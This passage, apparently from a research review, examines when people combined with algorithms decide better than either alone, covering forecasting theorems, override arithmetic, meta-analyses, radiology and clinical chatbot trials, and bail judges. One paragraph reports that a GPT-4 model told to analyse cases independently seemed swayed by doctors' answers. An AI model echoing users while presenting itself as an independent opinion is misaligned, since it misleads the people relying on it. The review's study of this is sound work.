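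The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on about 33 million ratings. Adding the guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the forecast's average squared error by 26%. A member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace the current one, which suggests that members knew something about the particular film. They may have disliked the trailer or heard a friend praise it.

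The algorithms did as well as members, or slightly better, on 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier and then said they had not seen. Most of these were popular older films with thousands of ratings. The members' advantage was larger for films that few people had rated. Chen and colleagues also compared how well each forecaster ranked one member's films. The members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

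This result gives an officer only limited support, because she is predicting somebody else's behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier study, a recommender predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than even friends and family did. The MovieLens study also used standard types of recommender, and a more advanced one might do better. Still, the study shows that millions of records can lack information that one person has and can report in a single number.

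### Why confidence is not enough

Confidence may be a poor guide to whether to follow an officer or the program, even if each sometimes knows more than the other. Chen and colleagues found that the confidence the MovieLens members reported in each guess added little to the forecast beyond the guess itself. The most confident members were also somewhat too optimistic.

Combining forecasts can reduce accuracy even when every forecaster's confidence is justified. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the claims to which she gives an 80% chance of fraud are fraudulent. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules for turning the probabilities of two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote or following the most confident forecaster. They prove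 that any such rule will in some situations be less accurate than even the worst forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The only real exception is that the rule may follow another forecaster who is completely certain.

The following 400 claims show how this can happen. A program and an officer each give a probability for every claim, and the office follows whichever probability is further from 50%.

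| Claims | Truth | Program's probability of fraud | Officer's probability of fraud | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | Fraudulent | 93% | 80% | Fraudulent (right) |
| 70 | Sound | 30% | 80% | Fraudulent (wrong) |
| 30 | Fraudulent | 30% | 60% | Sound (wrong) |
| 20 | Sound | 93% | 60% | Fraudulent (wrong) |

The officer and the program are both calibrated. The officer gives 350 claims an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and 280 of them are. He gives another 50 claims a 60% chance, and 30 of them are. The program gives 100 claims a 30% chance, and 30 of them are fraudulent. It gives the other 300 about a 93% chance, and 280 of them are. Alone, the program gets 350 of the 400 claims right and the officer gets 310. If the office follows whichever of the two is more confident about each claim, it gets only 280 right.

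The officer's 80% is accurate for her 350 claims as a whole, but none of the 70 claims to which the program gives only 30% is fraudulent. Her probability stops being accurate once we also take the program's into account, and she could not tell this from her own record.

Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing bad cases of this kind for any rule. If a rule does not always follow a given forecaster, its prediction must differ from hers at some combination of probabilities. They build a set of cases in which she is right at that combination and the rule is wrong, then add other cases that keep every forecaster calibrated without letting the rule match her accuracy. They do this for each forecaster and join the sets.

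The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that a particular office will do badly. It does show that the office needs to know how the officer and the program perform together, because rules for dividing cases between them depend on it. In the example, records of past claims would reveal what each pair of probabilities means, and the office could then get all 400 right. Real records would never be so tidy, but the office would still need that knowledge. Independent errors can help too, but the office can't count on them when its officers and its program rely on the same wage records.

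Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This exception for certainty is the same as Meehl's broken leg case. Being 95% sure is not enough to guarantee success, because that probability may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

### Counting overrides

The benefits office can work out how much it might gain from its officers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the program gets 850 right, an officer working alone gets 780 right, and both are wrong about 60. The officer is then right about 90 of the 150 claims the program gets wrong, and the program is right about 160 of the 220 she gets wrong. They disagree about these 250 claims, and the officer is right about 36% of them.

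If somebody could always choose the better of the two answers, the office would get 850 + 90 = 940 claims right. This is the ceiling as long as the office has to pick one of their answers and does not look for a third source of evidence. How close it gets depends on which of the program's marks the officer overrides:

| What the officer does | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Total claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
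| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Overrides selectively | 60 | 45 | 15 | 880 |
| Overrides more freely | 100 | 40 | 60 | 830 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 250 | 90 | 160 | 780 |
| Overrides only when she is right | 90 | 90 | 0 | 940 |

When an officer overrides a program's yes-or-no decision on a claim, she either corrects an error or creates one. If she makes *n* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by *n*(2*p* − 1), so she improves on the program only if more than half of her overrides are right. If she makes 100 overrides and 40 are right, she corrects 40 errors and creates 60, which leaves 20 more errors than the program would have made alone.

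Researchers distinguish two standards of success. *Augmentation* means that the person and the algorithm together do better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that they do better than either alone. The office that gets 830 claims right has achieved augmentation, because the officer alone would get 780 right. Synergy would require more than 850, the number the program would get right alone. A company that sells the program could truthfully report the gain of 50 without mentioning that the office would get 20 more claims right if the officer stopped overriding the program.

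As a program improves, it leaves fewer errors for a person to correct by overriding it. Suppose a new version gets 950 of the 1,000 claims right, and the officer is right about 30 of its 50 errors. If she still makes 100 overrides, at most 30 can be right and the rest replace right answers with wrong ones, so the total falls to 910 at best. An officer who has learned when to distrust the old program may therefore do harm if she keeps the same habits after an upgrade.

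The rule that more than half of overrides must be right does not apply when there are more than two possible answers. If the program can also send a claim to a specialist, the officer may replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged. Suppose that, of 100 overrides, 40 are right, 30 replace a correct answer and 30 replace one error with another. The office makes ten more correct decisions than it would have without the overrides, even though 60 of them were wrong.

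For numerical estimates, combining a person's answer with a model's can also produce a better answer than either gave alone. If a model values a house at £300,000, a person values it at £360,000 and it sells for £330,000, the average of the two estimates is exactly right. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish this gain from the gain that comes from picking the better of the two answers in each case. The ceiling of 940 includes only the gain from picking the better answer.

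### Outcomes nobody sees

All of this assumes that the office knows which decisions were right, but it usually doesn't know this for claims it pays without an investigation. The decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose the officer makes 60 overrides. In 20 she investigates a claim marked "pay", and she finds fraud in 15. In the other 40 she pays a claim marked "investigate", and the files close without a finding. If all 40 claimants were honest, she was right 55 times and raised the total number of correct decisions from 850 to 900, but if all 40 were fraudulent, she was right only 15 times and lowered it to 820. The records are consistent with both possibilities, so an office that treats every paid claim as legitimate will count all 40 payments as correct even if they were wrong.

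Bail decisions have the same gap, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Researchers can't simply fill in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have seen something not in the data. For example, she may release young men whose families come to court and detain those who come alone. If the released men mostly return for trial, an algorithm trained on their outcomes will underestimate the risk of those she detained.

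Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each hear 100 comparable defendants, with the lenient judge releasing 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 whom the lenient judge released. They let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of those 90 for detention and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court. They can then compare that number with the failures among the 80 whom the strict judge released, without guessing what any detained defendant would have done.

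This comparison depends on the judges receiving similar cases, which is plausible where courts assign judges more or less by rota. It also cannot show what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judge detains. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that predictions from administrative data can outperform judges. If so, the judges' private information did not make up for their errors overall, though some of it may have helped in particular cases.

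Chen and colleagues also had a selection problem, because members chose which films to watch. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that members seldom followed up with a rating, and the members' advantage remained. But this adjustment cannot correct for anything missing from the data that affected both the choice to rate a film and the rating itself.

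In the study of emergency departments, the researchers could learn something about both the patients whom physicians admitted and those they sent home. A physician decided whether to admit a patient, but usually a different specialist decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure. If a patient who had been sent home returned to hospital within 30 days, the researchers counted the original discharge as an error. The benefits office has no equivalent information about the claims its officers pay unless it investigates a random sample of them.

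### What the target leaves out

A person's judgment can also look worse than it is when she has an aim that the researchers did not measure. The outcome an algorithm predicts, called its *target variable*, rarely includes everything the decision is for. A judge may care about violence as well as missed court dates, or may hesitate to detain a man who would lose his job. If researchers score her only on whether defendants return for trial, they will count some of her deliberate choices as errors.

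The physicians' 55% accuracy gives an unnecessary night in hospital the same weight as sending home somebody who is seriously ill. Out of 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 420 needed to be in hospital. At the rates Alur and colleagues report, the physicians would have sent home about 4 of these and admitted about 440 other patients unnecessarily. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 would have sent home about 113 who needed care and admitted about 93 unnecessarily. The physicians' decisions are therefore better if missing one sick patient is more than about three times as bad as one needless admission, and most patients would probably think it is.

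The physicians do not do better in every comparison of this kind. A more cautious rule, which admits everyone with a score above 1, would send home about 8 patients who needed care but make around 50 fewer unnecessary admissions than the physicians did. The reported percentages are too rounded for a difference of 4 patients to mean much. So when the rule is set with the physicians' aim in mind, it performs about as well as they do, and its advantage is much smaller than the figures of 79% and 55% suggest.

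Some aims are harder to include in a rule. Suppose the benefits program predicts whether an investigation would find an overpayment. An officer pays a marked claim even though she suspects a small overpayment, because the claimant is about to lose her home and the office can recover the money later. If an auditor later finds the overpayment, her decision will count as a wrong override in the records. It may still have been a good decision, though not because she predicted better than the program. The office would have to decide whether officers may make such exceptions, and record the reason at the time, because an officer could explain any mistake as mercy once the overpayment has come to light.

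## What do experiments find when people decide with algorithmic advice?

Officers who override the benefits program too freely do better than they would alone but worse than the program would alone, which is augmentation without synergy. Experiments with real people and programs have found the same pattern on average. Detecting it takes three measurements on the same task: how well people do alone, how well the program does alone, and how well people do when they see its output. Without the second measurement, a study can show that the program helped people, but not whether people with its help did better than the program alone.

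### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments that reported all three measurements. The experiments come from 74 papers that met the criteria for inclusion, out of 5,126 found in a search covering January 2020 to June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several versions of a system, so there were 370 results in total. The participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online.

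The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in a price estimate. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary:

g = J × (average together − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

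The factor J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 officers work with the program and 20 without it, on 100 claims each. Those with the program get 83 claims right on average, those without it get 78, and the standard deviation is 8. The difference is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, and J is about 0.98 for 40 people, so g is about 0.61. If the program alone gets 85 claims right, a similar calculation puts the officers who use it about 0.25 standard deviations below the program.

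The real averages were close to these invented ones. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on the measures the researchers chose, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07).

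The figure of 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that results in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy, and any bias toward publishing favorable results would have made the synergy average look better than it is.

Neither average can tell us how many mistakes an office would make, because g also depends on how much officers vary. A loss of two claims in 100 gives a g of about −0.25 if the standard deviation among officers is 8, but about −0.5 if it is 4. The results also differed greatly, and about 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace.

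### Which of them is better alone

Part of this variation depended on the task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does between "pay" and "investigate", the person and the algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The data therefore do not establish synergy in creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

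Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI than decision-making does. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made a larger difference. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both confidence intervals exclude zero.

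One group of researchers obtained both results with the same design, interface and participant pool, and with an AI system that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On their own, people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. With the AI's advice, they judged about 690 out of 1,000 reviews correctly, but they would have got 730 right by always following it. If they overrode the AI 200 times, for example, 80 of those overrides must have been right and 120 wrong. In the bird task, people and AI together were right more often than either alone, so the participants must have accepted many of the AI's corrections while rejecting most of its mistakes.

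Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They rule out the simpler explanation that people just average their own performance with the AI's, because the average of 73% and 81% is 77%, not 90%.

The losses may have as much to do with who makes the final decision as with people's skill at judging advice. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision. In those systems, the better performer had the final say only when people outperformed the AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting the AI make the final decision after seeing the person's answer, but the analysis included too few such systems to compare.

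### Feedback and explanations

Developers often try to help people use AI better by showing how confident the system is or explaining its output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly affected the results, and suggested that researchers give these features less attention.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that this conclusion is premature. They went back to the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Participants usually had very little, because the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (being told the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition.

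Feedback might help people judge how much weight to give an algorithm's advice. Suppose the benefits program marks a claim and lists a missing wage record as the reason. The officer knows what the mark depends on, but not whether missing records usually indicate fraud. If she then learned how 30 such claims turned out, she could give marks based on missing records less weight, or more.

Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for conditions with and without feedback:

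| Conditions | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI gave explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI gave explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimate for explanations is positive only where participants also received feedback. But the intervals for both positive estimates include zero, so the re-analysis does not establish that feedback produces synergy. There is somewhat stronger evidence that conditions with explanations did better with feedback than without it. The difference was 0.60, but its interval also reaches down to zero, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

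A more serious limitation is that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that were easier to learn or participants who tried harder. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each of the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes some rival explanations less likely, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

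*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a separate meta-analysis of explanations from explainable AI (XAI). In studies with 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but this comparison can't show whether the advice or the explanation helped. Other studies, with 7,706 participants, compared advice with and without explanations and found that explanations added a small gain. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Berger and colleagues would expect roughly this small average gain if few of these studies gave feedback either.

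Feedback is harder to provide in an office than in a laboratory. The benefits office never finds out whether most of the claims it pays were sound, and an investigation may take months. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback helps people less. But the office could train its officers on old claims that it had chosen at random and fully investigated. For each claim, it would show them the mark, then the explanation, then the result.

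### Radiologists who moved towards the AI

An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that people ignoring the advice doesn't fully explain why people and AI might do worse together than the better one does alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed the X-rays of past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's estimated probability of each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories, so the radiologists sometimes had private information that could let the two together do better than either alone.

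Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. This standard may be wrong about some patients, but the main findings were much the same when they constructed the standard in other ways.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's opinion with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate still, so each contained information the other lacked. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

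The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Seeing a prediction reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%, and only 16% of them said they thought the tool was inaccurate. The predictions improved some assessments and worsened others, and these effects cancelled out on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but led to worse assessments when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed the assessments of those who would have been confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the condition.

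For somebody who reasons perfectly, extra information can't make decisions worse on average. To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. In a simplified form, their equation is

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. For the ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the strength is adjusted for what she already knows.

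Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having fluid around the lungs, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is four times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. If the output were all new evidence, she should multiply her odds by 4, giving 4 to 4, or 50%. But she and the AI have both looked at the same shadow, so her 20% already reflects some of that evidence. Among patients to whom she would give a 20% chance, the output might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the condition. The right odds are then 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.

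The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, a mistake Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had seen, although it came from the same image. If the radiologist in the example gives the AI half its proper weight (b = ½), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrives at 33%. The two mistakes partly offset each other, but her estimate is still too high.

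Automation neglect alone would not have made anyone worse off, because a radiologist who only underweights the AI still moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. But one who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own may move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a middling probability for a patient in whom she has already seen a suspicious shadow. Middling scores may be more common among sick patients than healthy ones overall, but among patients with a shadow like that they may be less common in the sick, whom the AI usually scores higher. She should then lower her estimate, but she raises it because she ignores the overlap.

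*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, so this mistake does not seem limited to radiologists.

Some radiologists also gained more from AI than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the data on the same 227 radiologists, using 15 diagnostic findings where Agarwal and colleagues had focused on two. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a difference of about five judgments in 1,000. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, although this association was weaker in several of Martin's checks. Both results are associations, so they do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would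 help them use AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate from their experiment's results that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Very few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The experiment did not test this arrangement in a hospital.

### Doctors with language models

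Unlike the radiologists, who saw a finished prediction, a doctor using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, and a poor question may get a poor answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested chatbot use in an experiment with 50 American doctors in late 2023. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

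The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The 92% overstates the quality of the advice the doctors received, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors had to write theirs during the test. So the doctors may have rejected good answers or never obtained them, and the trial did not test which.

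The chatbot was more useful when doctors had to decide how to manage a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial with 92 doctors and five cases. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case.

Two later trials gave doctors a more structured way of using AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues and a customised version of GPT-4. The 70 doctors pasted each case into it, so they did not have to think of a question. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other group answered first, then pasted in their answers and received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75%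 before seeing the AI's answers and 82% afterwards, though some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the second arrangement. They had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seemed to influence its analysis. A doctor could therefore mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion.

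The other trial used a newer model, GPT-5. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. Participants could name three possible diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group answered once, saw suggestions that the model had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer.

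The correct diagnosis was among the three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%. The suggestions were fixed, so poor questions can't explain why the doctors did worse than GPT-5. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

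The doctors could have scored about 91%, well above GPT-5 alone, if they had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the suggestion. Their 69 correct first answers were about a quarter of the group's total, so there were about 272 answers in all. In 247 of them (69 + 178), the first answer or the suggestion was right. The doctors evidently had knowledge that could have improved on the model's answers, but they missed too many of its good suggestions to match its score.

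The three diagnostic trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the first trial, AI help closed about a ninth of the gap between the doctors and the AI. It closed about half in the kidney trial, and more than half in both of Everett and colleagues' groups. The remaining difference between those groups and the AI could be due to chance, and their abstract gives the AI's score as 90% rather than 87%. The trials differ in their cases, scoring and models, so comparing them can't prove that structure explains the results. But the first two used the same cases and versions of the same model, so structure is a plausible explanation. Training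 may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

Combining the trials statistically does not yet add much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, only two of which could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in accuracy. Scores that covered both diagnosis and management rose by about 5 points, again in two studies, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from −32 to 41 points. In studies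 that also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not always outperform it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, gives a more favourable impression. Most of the studies reported that teams of people and AI did well, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

### Advice from stronger models

The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis appeared before July 2023, and many tested AI systems much weaker than current ones, so the average loss of 0.23 may not hold for current systems. That average combines tasks that people did better with tasks that the AI did better, and the proportion of each changes as models improve.

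The finding that gains and losses depend on whether people or AI perform better alone is more likely to last. If it holds, every task on which AI overtakes people will move from the group with gains to the group with losses, as long as people keep making the final decision in the same way. People would still do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The kidney trial with GPT-5 tested this prediction fairly directly, and its results agree with it. The results of the two GPT-4 trials are also consistent with it, although the loss in Everett and colleagues' trial is uncertain.

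The more hopeful finding for creative tasks may not hold up as well. It rests on 34 results, mostly from before people widely used language models to write. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute it to people supplying the knowledge or inspiration while the AI did the routine parts. If a model can now do both, a person who edits its text may make it worse, as the participants did with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues noted that studies of generative AI often did not test the AI alone, and such a loss can't be detected without that comparison.

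Better performance on written test cases also doesn't show that AI is better at the job, because somebody had already examined the patients in these trials, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, that review found that the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. A doctor may therefore still do better on a ward than a model that beats her on written cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues' result would then predict a gain from letting her decide.

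All this evidence about who is better alone comes from comparing different tasks, which may differ in other ways too. A stricter test would keep the task the same and vary the AI. Suppose officers who get 78% of claims right alone are randomly assigned programs that are right 65%, 78% or 91% of the time, and the office tells them how accurate their program is. If relative skill explains the results, officers using the weakest program should do better than it does alone, and officers using the strongest should do worse than it does alone. Giving half of each group feedback after every claim would also show whether officers could learn to avoid doing worse.

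## Do professionals improve decisions when they override algorithms?

In an experiment, a doctor who rejects good advice harms nobody, and researchers can check her decision against a known answer. But a judge who overrides a risk score may send somebody to jail, and it is often impossible to know what would have happened under the other decision. Economists have still estimated how well such overrides work, mostly in American criminal courts.

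### Bail judges in one American city

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant or detain him until his case ends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received an algorithm's scores for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detaining defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

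This is a good setting for measuring the value of overrides. The law allows these judges to consider only the two risks that the program scores, so a judge can't defend a wrong prediction by claiming another aim. Judges also usually decided from the report, before the hearing, so the researchers could read most of what each judge knew. The report included facts that the program didn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and a pretrial officer's comments.

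A judge who prefers to release more people will often override the program, even if she is no worse at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they imagined the program releasing the 80 with the lowest scores, and compared the rates of *misconduct* (a missed court date or a new arrest) in the two groups.

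Some of the program's 80 would in fact have been in jail, which is the selective labels problem again. To get around it, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw low-scoring defendants of about the same average risk, and if a judge released nearly all of hers, their outcomes showed roughly what that average was. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for such a group against the misconduct rate among those she released, then fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For the defendants the program recommended releasing, the line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. They repeated this for other cutoffs in the score.

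On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the program had decided whom to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the program and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants for release at random.

Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct had they been released, so the judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released.

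This is less certain than the comparison with the program. The 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance runs from about 41% to 97%. The estimate of 14.7% could easily be wrong by a percentage point or two, which is enough to close the gap with 15.9%. The conclusion that most judges did worse than the program held up when the researchers extended the line in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates, which, unlike arrests, don't depend on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood.

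### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the program in one group and called the rest "high-skill". The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may be no better than the program. On average, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the program's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above. Luck can't explain all of this difference, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

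The two groups overrode the program about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded data. The researchers modeled each group's habits by predicting the judges' decisions from the facts that the program used. If the judges had followed these habits exactly, both groups would have done slightly worse than the program. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used private information.

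The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct and was therefore a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense.

The weaker judges also overreacted to news. Occasionally a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The arrest provided almost no information about the other people waiting for a bail decision, and usually a different judge had released that defendant.

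Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about setting money bail. The better judges reported giving less weight to the defendant's race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The sample is small, and judges may not know what sways them, but the answers fit the court records, which show that the better judges demanded money less often and imposed conditions such as drug treatment or supervision more often. Some of their success may therefore come from reducing a defendant's risk after release rather than from predicting it better. A program that only recommends "release" or "detain" cannot reduce risk this way because it cannot choose a treatment.

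### Judges with and without a score

All the judges in that city saw the scores, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without them. A randomised trial of another pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, made that comparison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes it as the first of its kind in a real court. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases, with the judge receiving the score in a randomly chosen subset. Judges who received it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not misjudge who would reoffend detectably more or less often than judges without it. They might have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them.

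Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the score's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen it. The recommendations were wrong more often, mainly because following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not go on to reoffend. This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' study of the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies involved different courts and tools and addressed different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including the threshold at which a score leads to a recommendation for cash bail.

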